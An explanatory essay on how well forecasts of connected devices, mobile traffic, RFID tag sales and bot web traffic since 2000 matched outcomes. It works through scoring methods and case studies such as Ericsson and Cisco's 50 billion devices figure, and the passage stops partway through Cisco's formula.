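# How accurate forecasts of connected devices and machine traffic have been since 2000

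## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Since about 2000, companies and international bodies have published forecasts of how many objects would be connected to the internet, how much data would pass through networks and machines, and when automated programs would request more web pages than people do. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened because their target dates have passed.

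Some forecasts have been too high and others too low. In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the Swedish network-equipment maker Ericsson, told shareholders to expect 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and the networking company Cisco published the same figure a year later. The actual number fell far short. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) reports that by 2016 both companies had cut their forecasts to around 30 billion. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, underestimated how quickly bot traffic would grow. In March 2026 he forecast that AI bots could exceed human web traffic by 2027, according to the OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026). On June 3, 2026 he announced that bot traffic had already passed human traffic and said it "happened faster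 than I predicted", as quoted in Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

To say how large either miss was, one first has to know what the forecaster was counting.

### What the numbers count

A connected device is any object with its own network connection. Some firms include phones, tablets and computers in their counts, while others count only the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning meters, cars, cameras, sensors and other connected objects outside those categories. An older trade term for much of the IoT is machine-to-machine communication (M2M), in which devices exchange data without a person taking part. For 2016, IEEE Spectrum gave two estimates of the devices in use. The analyst firm Gartner estimated 6.4 billion, excluding phones, tablets and computers, and IHS Markit estimated 17.6 billion, including them. Part of the gap presumably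 comes from differences in method, but an accurate forecast that included phones, tablets and computers could still appear too high by a factor of 2.75 if checked against a count that excluded them.

The number of devices also differs from the number of connections. A dozen gadgets in a house may share one broadband line, while a single truck may carry two SIMs, the chips that identify a subscriber to a mobile network. Some forecasters count only SIMs. Mackenzie's *IoT forecast*, a methodology document from the consultancy Analysys Mason, defines wireless IoT connections as "typically unattended SIMs communicating with each other" on cellular or low-power long-range networks, which excludes a thermostat on home Wi-Fi. Similarly, the number of mobile subscriptions differs from the number of people using them. Ericsson's *Forecast methodology* (2026) notes that many people hold several subscriptions,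 that operators take time to delete inactive ones, and that in some developing regions several people share one.

Shipments are the number of devices sold in a year, while the installed base is the number in use and connected at a given date. To estimate the installed base, analysts collect annual sales from manufacturers and distributors, subtract a percentage for devices that owners replace or throw away, and add what remains from earlier years. Some also survey buyers to learn how many devices ever go online. Bill Morelli of IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that owners switch on about 90% of communications devices but connect perhaps half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

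These assumptions matter as much as the sales data. Suppose manufacturers ship 100 million of some gadget every year. Owners hold 500 million of them if each lasts five years, or 800 million if each lasts eight. If only half ever go online, the installed base of connected devices is 250 or 400 million. The outcome used to score a device forecast is therefore also an estimate, and two honest analysts can disagree about it by a wide margin.

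Data volume has a more settled unit, the byte. Forecasters state large totals in exabytes (EB), or billions of gigabytes, usually per month. They still have to say which networks they cover and whether they include fixed wireless access, which is home broadband over a mobile network. Ericsson estimates the world's mobile traffic from measurements in around 100 live networks and states its forecasts for the month of December.

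The bot share of web traffic is usually a share of requests, which is a poor guide to its share of bytes. A browser opens a page by requesting an HTML file, which holds the text and structure, then requests images, scripts and app data separately. A bot, meaning a program that requests online content automatically, may need only the HTML, so bots make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Prince's announcement used the page-request share, which Hello Partner gave as 57.2%. The all-request share that month was 35.2%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which used data from the same company. The two figures imply that, per page request, people generated about two and a half times as many requests of all kinds as bots did.

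Neither share measures how many bytes bots moved. An evening of streamed video can use more bytes than many thousands of HTML files. Cloudflare Radar's public dashboard, *Worldwide Overview*, reports traffic distribution in bytes and bot traffic in page requests. Cloudflare's posts are sometimes less precise. In the post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote that more than 50% of "traffic on the Internet" was now non-human, a much larger claim than the page-request figure can support.

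### Who makes the forecasts, and for what

Equipment makers forecast demand for the networks they sell. Ericsson says it uses its forecasts for internal decisions and planning and for "market communications", so the same numbers inform its planning and its marketing. Analyst firms write for other companies and for investors. Peter Middleton of Gartner told IEEE Spectrum that such projections help companies decide whether to enter a new area and help venture capitalists decide where to invest. Vernon Turner of IDC advised readers to treat estimates of a young market as a signal and not to dwell on the specific numbers, which is sensible but hard to do when planning a factory's capacity.

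The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, publishes forecasts that its members use in their own planning and in arguments with governments over radio spectrum. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, uses traffic estimates to judge how much spectrum mobile networks will need. Cloudflare began by measuring the requests that pass through its network and later made forecasts. It also sells website owners tools for controlling AI crawlers, a business that benefits when bots' share of traffic rises.

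### The forecast ratio and the delay

The simplest score is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast divided by the outcome. A ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. These errors are proportionally equal, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest a tendency to forecast too high. The median or geometric mean is a safer way to summarize a set of forecasts.

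A smaller source of confusion is that the percentage error depends on whether the miss is divided by the forecast or by the outcome. In November 2019 Ericsson forecast 160 EB a month of mobile data traffic for 2025, and the outcome was 146, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). The outcome was 9% short of the forecast, or the forecast was 10% too high. These figures are close, but when a forecast is four times the outcome, the same miss can be reported as "75% short" or "300% too high".

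A second score, the delay, is the number of years by which the world reached the forecast level late. It follows from the ratio and from how fast the quantity was growing after the target date:

delay = log(forecast ratio) / log(1 + annual growth)

Ericsson's forecast of total network traffic, including fixed wireless access, illustrates the formula. The company forecast 213 EB a month for 2025, and the actual figure was 203, a ratio of 1.05. Traffic was growing at about 22% a year, so the delay was roughly three months. Later figures are consistent with this, as traffic had reached about 220 EB a month by the second quarter of 2026. In a market growing at 5% a year, the same ratio would have meant a delay of a year, and if growth had stopped altogether, traffic would never have reached the forecast. A large ratio in a fast-growing market can therefore be a less serious error than a small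 ratio in a slow one.

Some forecasts, like Prince's, name a date and leave the level implicit. They can be scored only on delay, which is negative when the event comes early. Prince first expected the crossing at the end of 2027 and later in early 2027. If the June 2026 announcement is taken as the crossing, it came about a year and a half before the first date and somewhat over half a year before the second. Prince conceded that the exact date was unclear because the data were "a bit messy", according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Cloudflare (2025), in its review of that year, reported that bots were already ahead of people on page requests in January 2025, but on the share of all requests they had still not passed people in June 2026.

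A fair score also has to specify which version of a forecast is being scored, because forecasters revise. Ericsson, for example, lowered its traffic forecast several times after 2019. Later versions are usually more accurate because they have a shorter horizon, the number of years between the forecast and its target date. Scoring only the last version would therefore credit the forecaster with accuracy that came largely from forecasting later.

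### Splitting a miss into base and growth

Most of these forecasts start from a current count and apply a growth rate. Either can be wrong, and a simple identity separates the two:

forecast / outcome = (assumed base / true base) × ((1 + assumed growth) / (1 + true growth))^horizon

The first factor is the base error and the second the growth error. Growth here means the average compound rate over the whole horizon.

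In an invented example, a forecaster believes that 10 billion devices are in use and expects 32% growth a year for five years, so they forecast 40 billion. There are actually 8 billion, and they grow at 20% a year to 20 billion. The forecast ratio is 40/20, or 2. The base error is 10/8, or 1.25, and the growth error is (1.32/1.20)^5, or 1.61. Their product is 2.01, which matches the forecast ratio apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where the two errors add, growth accounts for about two thirds of the total error. The number of devices will reach 40 billion just under four years late if growth continues at 20% a year, or more than seven years late if it drops to 10%.

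Over ten years, the base error stays at 1.25 but the growth error rises to 2.59, and together they give a ratio of 3.2. Long forecasts can therefore fail badly even when their assumptions look only slightly optimistic in any one year.

Errors in the base and the growth rate can also cancel. If the same forecaster had started from 5 billion devices and kept the 32% growth rate, the forecast would have been 20 billion, almost exactly right, even though the base was far too low and the growth rate far too high. A good ratio is therefore weak evidence of a good method, especially from a single forecast.

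A mismatch of definitions appears in this arithmetic as a base error. The two counts for 2016 differ by a factor of 2.75, which is about as large as the error from assuming 55% annual growth for four years when the true rate is 20%. Splitting the error into base and growth is only meaningful if the assumed base, the true base and the outcome all count the same things. Even then, the true base can change, because companies such as Ericsson revise their historical figures when operators correct their reports.

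### Exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year. Nothing with a limited market can do this forever. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, which starts out almost exponentially and then flattens towards a ceiling. In its standard form, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 2% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 98% of what it would be with no ceiling, and it drops to half by the midpoint, where the curve starts to bend over.

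The ceiling has almost no effect on the early data, which is a problem for forecasters. The table shows three hypothetical markets that start at 1 billion devices and have the same unhindered growth rate of 25% a year. One has no ceiling, and the others have ceilings of 50 billion and 20 billion.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 50 billion | Ceiling of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
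| 5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 28.4 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 32.0 | 16.4 |

After five years the highest figure is only 10% above the lowest, and real counts of devices are far too rough to detect that difference. After twenty years the highest is more than five times the lowest. If a forecaster in the third market measures everything perfectly for the first five years and extends the average growth of 22.6% a year, the forecast for year 20 is 59 billion. The outcome is 16 billion, so the ratio of forecast to outcome is 3.6. All of that error is growth error, even though the forecaster measured past growth correctly.

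Fitting an S-curve to early data does not make a forecast reliable. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting theory and practice, lists predicting the final ceiling from early measurements among the method's main difficulties. It describes a study that made 35,000 fits to simulated data with random noise to determine how uncertain the fitted curve is for a given stretch of data and measurement error. It also reports that fitted curves are biased toward flattening as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, and that noisier data increase this bias. Replacing an exponential with a fitted S-curve may therefore turn a forecast that is too high into one that is too low.

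Forecasters have also long underestimated trends. Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) points to energy forecasters who expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year while it kept its pace, and to UN demographers who repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady before they did. The essay advises understanding the process behind a trend where possible, and otherwise suggests expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. This default is crude and depends on when one says the trend began, but it guards against assuming that the trend must level off now.

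Forecasters have some knowledge of the process that determines how many devices are connected. Mackenzie starts from things that might get a connection, such as cars in use, cattle, or gas and water pipelines, and applies an assumed adoption rate to each. The number of cars limits the number of connected cars, and a fit to past sales could not supply that limit. The adoption rates are still a matter of judgement, and the method leaves out products that nobody has invented yet.

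### Reference classes

Neither a growth model nor a sum over cars and cattle shows how far to trust the result. One can judge that from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. This means collecting earlier forecasts of the same kind and horizon, computing their ratios, and seeing how they spread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ratios had a median of 1.5 and ran from 0.9 to 2.5. A new forecast of 30 billion would then suggest an outcome nearer 20 billion, and anything from 12 to 33 billion would be consistent with past experience. The method does not require a theory of why the earlier forecasters were wrong.

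It requires choosing a class of past forecasts for comparison, and the choice can determine the answer. Ericsson (2026) expects cellular IoT connections to approach 8 billion by the end of 2031. One possible comparison is with the company's own six-year forecasts of subscriptions. By the figures in IEEE Techblog, its 2019 forecasts for 2025 had forecast-to-actual ratios of 0.99 for smartphones and 0.88 for 5G, which would make 8 billion look sound or even low. Another is with equipment makers' forecasts of connected objects, including the 50 billion forecast, which would suggest a shortfall. Cellular IoT resembles both classes. Operators bill for these connections and can count them, as they do with phones, but demand depends on businesses putting SIMs into machines, and the early device forecasters badly overestimated how quickly objects would go online.

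A collection of forecasts drawn from memory or press coverage will overstate the typical error, because people remember and quote the spectacular ones. Forecasts of the same quantity for the same year are also not independent, because one surprise in the market can make all of them inaccurate. Twenty forecasts of connected devices in 2020 may hold little more information than two or three independent ones.

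## Forecasts of the early 2000s: radio tags, appliances and machine-to-machine links

Forrester Research, an American technology advisory firm, counted 500 million devices connected to the internet in 2003. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, attributes the count to Forrester's chief executive, George Colony, and uses it as a starting point for Cisco's forecast of 50 billion devices by 2020. In about 2001, Forrester had already forecast that the number of internet devices would rise from 100 million to more than 14 billion in 2010. It expected cheap chips to put nearly everything that runs on electricity online.

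In February 2005, Colony told BusinessWeek that there were 750 million devices and that he still expected 14 billion by the end of the decade (interview reproduced in The Pondering Primate's *From 750 Million To 14 Billion Devices*, 2005). Forrester's counts had grown by a little over 20% a year since 2003, but they now had to grow by more than 60% a year for nearly six years to reach 14 billion.

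IMS Research, a firm that tracked the installed base, expected the total to pass 5 billion in August 2010, according to The Retail Bulletin's *Internet connected devices about to pass the 5 billion milestone*. That gives a forecast ratio of 2.8. The research firm Strategy Analytics put the total at almost 12 billion for the end of 2014, according to The Fonecast's *By 2020 there'll be four internet-connected devices for every person* (2014). The world therefore probably reached 14 billion during 2015, about five years late. If growth had continued at its 2003–2005 rate, there would have been only about 2.5 billion devices in 2010, half the actual total. Growth sped up after 2005, as Forrester expected, but by much less than its forecast required.

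A forecast from 1995 came closer. Christian Huitema, a French network researcher, predicted that 12 billion machines would be on the internet by 2020, according to a database of predictions at Elon University. By Strategy Analytics' count, the total reached 12 billion about five years early. But Huitema's examples were heart devices and car brakes, which suggests a narrower count without phones and computers. Gartner's narrower count was only about half his number in 2016.

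### A mobile link for every refrigerator

In August 2001 NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, raised its forecast of Japanese demand for mobile phones in 2010 from 360 million to 570 million. Japan had about 120 million people, but the forecast included subscriptions held by machines. Links to 90 million television sets, 50 million cameras and 40 million refrigerators accounted for most of the increase, according to The Japan Times' *DoCoMo ups expectations for demand* (2001). The company also imagined putting 30 million small transmitters in parcels, collecting them after delivery and using each one 100 times a year, enough for 3 billion parcels.

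A talk that DoCoMo's president, Keiji Tachikawa, gave the same year suggests where the total came from. As Knowledge at Wharton reported it, Tachikawa listed Japan's 100 million cars, 50 million personal computers, 20 million pets and 40 million refrigerators, and said that about 570 million objects in all could be wired for communication. The forecast of demand therefore equalled the number of objects that could conceivably be connected, including every refrigerator in Japan. Analysys Mason would apply an adoption rate to such a total, but DoCoMo seems to have assumed that adoption would reach 100% within nine years.

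Japan passed 100 million mobile subscriptions in December 2007, when growth was already slowing, according to NTT DoCoMo. The total for 2010 cannot have been far above that, so the forecast was about five times too high. TMCnet's *It is Predicted that Japanese Mobile Subscribers Will Reach 107.9 Million* (2006) left out the appliances and forecast 107.9 million subscribers for the end of 2010, which was far more accurate, though it covered a shorter period.

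Tachikawa also expected non-voice subscribers to bring in 80–90% of DoCoMo's business within ten years. NTT DoCoMo reported that data made up 46% of its monthly revenue per user in the year to March 2010, up from 42% a year earlier. Business did move from voice to data, but DoCoMo then had only 56 million subscriptions, too few to include many connected cameras and refrigerators. The growth must have come mostly from people using their phones.

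### What the ITU wrote in 2005

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released its report *The Internet of Things* at a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005. Many readers learned of it from a news agency story, carried in Breitbart's *Machines and objects to overtake humans on the Internet* (2005), which opened by saying that machines "will take over from humans as the biggest users of the Internet". The ITU had written more cautiously that humans "may become the minority" among those who generate and receive traffic, and it gave no year. The closest it came to a numerical forecast, as TechSpot's *Machines to overtake humans on the Internet* reported, was that experts were counting on tens of billions of human and inanimate users "in future decades", compared with 875 million internet users at the time.

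The ITU's claim has held if it is about the number of users. Strategy Analytics' count for 2014 implies more than 8 billion connected objects other than computers, smartphones and tablets, when the world had about 7 billion people. If the claim is about traffic, whether it has held depends on the unit of measurement, as it does for bots. Bots are also software, whereas the ITU was writing about sensors, smart homes and electronic tags.

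A prediction that something "may" happen at an unstated time is hard to get wrong, so the ITU deserves only modest credit for it. Forecasters could still get the direction of change wrong. In the announcement that gave the 14 billion figure, Forrester also said that the Web's days were numbered and that programs people would use once and throw away would help replace it. People still browse the Web a quarter of a century later. The ITU was firmer in expecting developing countries, especially China and India, to help shape the new technology. By 2015 Chinese firms were taking market share in parts of tag manufacture, according to *RFID market exceeds $10-billion milestone in 2015* (Das, 2015).

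### The five-cent tag

The ITU called radio-frequency identification (RFID) the most mature of the technologies involved, according to RFID Journal's *UN Publishes “Internet of Things” Report* (2005). An RFID system consists of readers and tags, and the cheap tags are passive, meaning they have no battery. As Sarma (2012) explains in *How Inexpensive RFID Is Revolutionizing the Supply Chain*, the reader sends out a radio signal, and the tag's antenna absorbs some of the energy, which powers a small chip. The tag then reflects back a signal that encodes its identity. Because many tags may be in range at once, the reader and tags follow an anti-collision procedure that lets the reader identify each tag individually. Ultra-high frequency (UHF) tags work over a few metres, and the trade now sells them as RAIN. Contactless bank cards and passports use a shorter-range type at high frequency (HF).

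Sanjay Sarma, David Brock and Kevin Ashton founded the Auto-ID Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999 to make such tags cheap enough for ordinary goods. Each tag would store only a number of 64 or 96 bits, because less memory meant a smaller, cheaper chip. A lookup service modelled on the internet's domain name system would use that number to find a record on a server.

*Towards the 5¢ Tag* (Sarma, 2001) describes how radio tags, which then cost 50 cents or more, might be made for five cents. The chip alone cost about 20 cents, the antenna and the assembly about 5 cents each, and turning the result into a finished label often more than 10. To meet the target, each of these could cost only about one cent. Finished silicon cost about 4 cents per square millimetre, so the chip could measure only about half a millimetre on each side. At that size, sawing, testing and handling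 chips by the usual methods would cost more than the silicon, and most of the paper covers ways to avoid this.

Sarma estimated world demand at 400 million tags a year at the 2001 price. He expected demand to be "explosively larger" at five cents, and to equal the demand for barcodes at one cent. If the center's sponsors and the US Postal Service tagged every item they handled, they would need 555 billion tags a year. Like DoCoMo's figure, this was a count of potential uses, but Sarma did not present it as a forecast. He warned that mass supply would still be several years away even after a five-cent prototype worked.

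The price forecast held up fairly well. In *Tag Cost and ROI*, RFID Journal recalled its conclusion that volumes would bring the price down to five cents in 2007. Ashton wrote in RFID Journal's *Whither the Five-Cent Tag?* (2010) that large buyers were paying about six cents by December 2010, or five cents in 2001 money. Ashton had championed the target, and his figure for large orders came from one unnamed vendor; the average price that year was around 15 cents. The research firm IDTechEx estimated 2019 sales of 15 billion UHF tags worth $953 million, according to RFID Roundup's *20.1 Billion RFID Tags to Be Sold in 2019, Finds IDTechEx Research* (2019). That is an average of 6.4 cents, or about 4.4 cents in 2001 money.

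Demand did not surge as Sarma had expected when tag prices fell. The center had estimated that, with conventional technology, makers would have to sell 30 billion tags a year before the price fell to five cents, according to eWeek's *RFID*. Large buyers were paying close to five cents when the whole industry sold perhaps a tenth as many. In 2012, Sarma blamed costs other than the tag itself. Installing a reader often cost more than the reader, and companies struggled to feed its data into decades-old software. Suppliers complained that they paid for the tags while retailers took the benefit. Business was also good until 2008, and few managers saw an urgent reason to change.

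### Mandates and a trillion tags

For a while, large buyers seemed likely to create the market. Gillette ordered 500 million tags from the start-up Alien Technology. In 2003 Walmart announced that its top suppliers would have to tag their shipments to it, and the US Defense Department and other retailers followed. Walmart's programme began in January 2005, and Allen Nogee of the research firm In-Stat guessed that perhaps 60% of the suppliers could comply at first, as ClickZ's *RFID Tag Market to Swell Tenfold by 2009* reported.

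The mandates mostly concerned pallets and cases, which forecasters expected to need very large numbers of tags. RFID Gazette (2005) forecast 3.1 billion for 2006. In 2008, only about 325 million tags were used to meet retailers' demands, according to *Dynamic Evolution of RFID Market* (2010), a European Communications Office study for European radio regulators that set out to compare past expectations with sales.

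In January 2006 In-Stat forecast that makers would produce 33 billion tags of all kinds in 2010, more than 25 times the number for 2005. IndustryWeek's *RFID Tags Will Balloon To 33 Billion By 2010* quoted Nogee, who credited Walmart's mandate for the projected growth. In October 2004 IDTechEx had written in *One Trillion Tags in 2015* that it "may be 2015" before a trillion items were tagged in one year. It presented this as the cautious view, given the obstacles of cost, privacy and radio rules. In 2009 IDTechEx forecast 24.7 billion tags for 2014 and 710 billion for 2019.

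| Forecast of tags per year | Target year | Forecast (billions) | Later count (billions) | Forecast ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Stat, 2006 | 2010 | 33 | about 2.5–3 | 11–13 | about 11 years |
| IDTechEx, 2009 | 2014 | 24.7 | 7.8 | 3.2 | about 6 years |
| IDTechEx, 2004 | 2015 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 110 | not yet reached |
| IDTechEx, 2009 | 2019 | 710 | 20.1 | 35 | not yet reached |

The count for 2010 is interpolated between 2.3 billion tags in 2009 and 7.8 billion in 2014. The other counts are IDTechEx's own, so another firm's definitions cannot explain its forecasting errors.

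In-Stat also started from a higher base, counting 1.3 billion tags in 2005, while IDTechEx's *RFID Market $2.77Bn in 2006 to $12.35Bn in 2010* (2006), published the same week, counted 600 million. IDTechEx later put the 2005 total at about 1 billion. Depending on which IDTechEx figure is right, the base accounts for between a tenth and a third of In-Stat's error on a logarithmic scale, and its growth forecast accounts for the rest.

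IDTechEx's forecast for 2019 did not have this problem, because the firm had a good count for 2009. It assumed that tag sales would grow by 77% a year for ten years, but they grew by 24%. Its forecast of the market's value was much closer than its forecast of tag numbers. It expected the whole RFID market to be worth $27.6 billion in 2019, which was 2.4 times the $11.6 billion it later reported, while the number of tags it forecast was 35 times the actual number. The errors differ because the forecast implied a price of about 1.5 cents per passive tag, less than a quarter of what UHF tags actually cost. PIworld's *Change in Technology* reported that Peter Harrop of IDTechEx had predicted an average price of just under one cent in 2016 for tags on individual items, many of them printed without a silicon chip. Without tags that cheap, it was not realistic to expect hundreds of billions of low-value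 packages to be tagged.

Other forecasts of the period covered only some regions or uses. A 2007 study for BRIDGE, a project funded by the European Commission, forecast that Europe alone would buy about 87 billion tags in 2022. It assumed, among other things, that a quarter of non-food items in shops would carry tags. The whole world used about 34 billion UHF chips in 2022. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published a forecast that logistics would use 450 million UHF tags in 2009. IDTechEx counted about 670 million UHF tags for that year, and some 200 million clothing labels account for most of the difference.

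Clothing became the most important market for radio tags. Shops wanted to know which sizes were on the shelf, and staff with handheld readers could count a stack of jeans in moments. Das reported that by 2015 clothing accounted for 3.75 billion of the 9.1 billion tags sold. The forecasters of 2004 correctly predicted that retailers would tag individual items, but many had expected pallets and cases to lead, whereas item tagging grew from clothing.

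Forecasts became more accurate once this market was growing steadily. The RAIN Alliance, the trade body for UHF tags, said in 2019 that the industry had expected since about 2014 to sell more than 20 billion chips a year by 2020, according to iConnect007's *RAIN RFID Technology Growing Fast Across Many Markets* (2019). Later shipments suggest that sales did reach that level. According to Mind RFID's *Chips sales rising*, VDC Research forecast in November 2022 that makers would ship 38 billion chips in 2023, and they shipped 44.8 billion. The ratio of forecast to actual shipments was 0.85.

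Five makers shipped a record 52.8 billion chips in 2024, according to the RAIN Alliance (2025). RFID Journal's *RAIN Alliance Report Finds 2024 Tags Sales Approached 53 Billion* reported that the alliance expected about 64 billion for 2025. The alliance later counted 42.7 billion, so its forecast, made about a year ahead, was 50% too high. The 2025 count covers four makers instead of five, which may explain part of the fall. The alliance blames excess stocks and uncertainty over tariffs, and ABI Research's *2025 Was a Difficult Year for UHF RFID* calls the fall the first major decrease in shipments.

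In the *2025 RAIN RFID Market Report*, Krebs (2025) still forecasts more than 115 billion chips a year by 2029. To reach that, shipments would have to grow 28% a year from the 2025 count, compared with about 11% a year over the previous four years. Even at 20% annual growth, UHF shipments would not reach a trillion a year until about 2042.

### If tags count as connected things

The RAIN Alliance says its technology "connects billions of everyday items to the internet". If tagged items count as connected devices, several of the failed forecasts look more accurate. Makers had sold about 6 billion tags of all kinds by the start of 2008, according to the European Communications Office, and sold more than 4 billion in the next two years. Adding all of them to the 5 billion devices of August 2010 gives over 15 billion, slightly more than Forrester's 14 billion. Forrester could claim that it meant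 to include tags, since its statement of about 2003 listed RFID among the technologies of its "extended Internet".

The forecast of 50 billion connected devices for 2020 was also met, a year early, if radio tags are counted. Makers sold 15.4 billion UHF chips in 2018 and 20.1 billion tags of all kinds in 2019. Adding the 17.6 billion devices that IHS Markit counted in 2016 gives 53 billion.

These totals mix devices in use with tags sold. Many passive tags are thrown away with the packaging or price label, so most of those sold by 2010 were probably no longer in use. Counting only about one year's sales as tags in use gives a total of 7.5 to 8 billion for 2010 and a ratio of about 1.8 for Forrester's forecast. Depending on how long a tag is assumed to last, the forecast was therefore anywhere from slightly too low to nearly twice the actual total.

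A stronger reason to leave tags out is that a passive tag has no network connection of its own. It responds only when a reader powers it, returning a number that other machines look up. A printed barcode works in much the same way, except that it needs a line of sight and usually identifies a type of product instead of a single item. If tags counted as connected devices, it would be hard to exclude barcodes, and printers were already producing about 10 trillion of those a year in 2005, according to RFID Gazette.

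## How the figure of 50 billion devices by 2020 was calculated

Ericsson and Cisco both forecast 50 billion connected devices for 2020, but neither published a calculation that produces that figure. Ericsson listed things that might go online by 2020, which add up to between 20 and 35 billion. Cisco described a starting count and a growth rate that together give fewer than 5 billion. Because their forecasts matched, the two companies appeared to have reached the figure independently.

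### A vision at Ericsson

Hans Vestberg, then Ericsson's finance chief and soon to be its chief executive, used the figure in September 2009, although press accounts usually trace it to 2010. He told a conference in Paris that "we can see some 50 billion connections in 2020", according to Total Telecom's *Mobile broadband subs to hit 3bn in five years* (2009). He added that they would not all be in use at once and would not all belong to people. Miguel Blockstrand of Ericsson, interviewed in IoT Global Network's *The Networked Society*, said the number came from a 2009 strategy review "that looked at the way society was heading". To enter the market quickly, Ericsson then bought a platform for connecting devices from Telenor Connexion, which sold machine-to-machine services.

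Ericsson called the number a vision. Vestberg used the word in his letter in the 2009 annual report, quoted in a business-school case by Boston University (2011). In April 2010 he repeated "the company's vision" to shareholders, according to Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010). He seems to have chosen the word deliberately. At a press conference in Barcelona that February, he said "we forecast" when he gave figures for mobile subscriptions in 2015. The press did not keep the distinction, and Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) reported that he had predicted 50 billion devices.

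Comparing the figure with the outcome is still fair, because Ericsson gave it a date, bought a business to pursue it and urged mobile operators to prepare for it. But the result is weak evidence of how accurate the company's data-based forecasts of subscriptions and traffic are.

Ericsson's managers aimed high because they thought earlier forecasts had been too low. Many in the industry had once believed that mobile subscriptions would level off at 1 billion, Vestberg told Mehta (2010) in *Ericsson CEO*, but there were more than 4.6 billion by the end of 2009. He concluded that the industry overestimates the next two or three years and underestimates the next ten. Marie Westrin, who had worked on mobile networks at Ericsson since the start of the GSM standard, said in Ericsson's *50 billion connections?* that the company's forecasts had always been "way below the real figures" and that there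 might be "50 or 60 billion" connections in ten years.

This argument relied on forecasts of phone subscriptions. Forecasts of connected objects would have suggested a downward correction instead. NTT DoCoMo's forecast for 2010, which included 40 million refrigerators, would soon prove five times too high, and Forrester's forecast of 14 billion devices for the same year nearly three times too high.

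The number also stayed the same even though it counted connections in Paris and devices in Barcelona. In May 2010 a Forrester analyst who had watched Ericsson's investor presentation described up to 50 billion things, such as cars, appliances and cargoes, that would join 5 billion people on the network "over the next decade and a half", or by about 2025. By June 2011 the 50 billion were mobile connections, according to ITWeb's *Ericsson predicts 50bln connected devices* (2011), which would exclude a television on home Wi-Fi. If Ericsson had calculated the total from a definition, changing the definition should have changed the total.

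### Adding up Ericsson's list

In February 2011 Ericsson began to speak of "more than" 50 billion devices, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011). Ericsson's white paper of that year, *More than 50 billion connected devices*, lists its forecasts for 2020 under the heading "Numbers behind the number": 3 billion subscribers with enough money to buy information around the clock; 1.5 billion vehicles; 3 billion electricity, water and gas meters; and a cumulative 100 billion processors shipped, each able to communicate. In mature markets, each subscriber would typically own 5 to 10 connected devices.

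| Item | Devices in 2020 (billions) |
|---|---|
| 3 billion subscribers with 5–10 devices each | 15–30 |
| Vehicles | 1.5 |
| Utility meters | 3 |
| Sum | 19.5–34.5 |
| Still needed to reach 50 billion | 15.5–30.5 |

This sum relies on assumptions that favor Ericsson. It assigns all 3 billion subscribers the number of devices that the white paper attributes to mature markets, although the company expected much of the new middle class to be in China and India. It also counts every vehicle and every meter in the world as connected. The same paper mentions a rule requiring smart metering for 80% of the European Union's meters by 2020, so even a legal mandate in a rich region would not have connected all of them. Like DoCoMo, Ericsson counted objects that could be connected, without applying an adoption rate.

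Between 15 and 30 billion devices remain unaccounted for. If the 3 billion subscribers owned them all, each subscriber would need about 15 devices in total instead of 5 to 10. If the rest of the world's population owned them, each person would need between three and six, but Ericsson did not expect these nearly 5 billion people to have the means to be such customers.

The processors are the only item on the list large enough to fill the gap, but that figure counts shipments over many years, while the 50 billion counts devices in use at one time. Many of the processors shipped by 2020 would have been discarded. Others would be inside the phones, cars and meters already on the list, often several to a machine. The gap would be filled only if between 15% and 31% of all the processors ever shipped were in other objects that were still in use and online. The white paper gives examples, including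 vending machines, coffee makers and individual trees, but does not count them.

In *Preparing for the Connected Devices Explosion*, a set of Ericsson slides from September 2011, Vuckovic (2011) assumes that phones and mobile broadband will account for about 10 billion of the 50 billion connections, and adds that the rest "must come from new categories". The wording suggests that Ericsson started from the total and then looked for devices to fill it. A later slide attributes all 50 billion to M2M and lists another 6 billion connections for people.

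Vuckovic's slides also contain a forecast of M2M connections that can serve as a check. It shows connections growing by about 60% a year on a chart that ends in 2016 and whose scale stops at 5 billion. Even if connections reached 5 billion in 2016 and kept growing at 60% a year, there would be about 33 billion in 2020, which is less than the 40 billion that the new categories had to supply.

Ericsson may have reached 50 billion more simply, by multiplying the number of mobile subscriptions by ten. In the white paper, it puts subscriptions at well over 5 billion and, in the next lines, envisions "an order of magnitude increase" in connected devices over the coming decade. No Ericsson document presents this as the method, but it matches the figure better than the list does. A tenfold increase in ten years requires growth of 26% a year, starting from a market made up almost entirely of phones.

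### Cisco's two inputs

Dave Evans, the chief futurist of Cisco's consulting group, published the company's forecast in April 2011. Unlike Ericsson, Evans described a method. It started from the 500 million devices that Forrester had counted in 2003, a round number that its chief executive gave in a conference speech, as IT World Canada reported. Evans then assumed that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years, which is growth of 13.9% a year. The number of devices in any later year is therefore:

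devices = 500 million × 2^((year − 2003) / 5.32)

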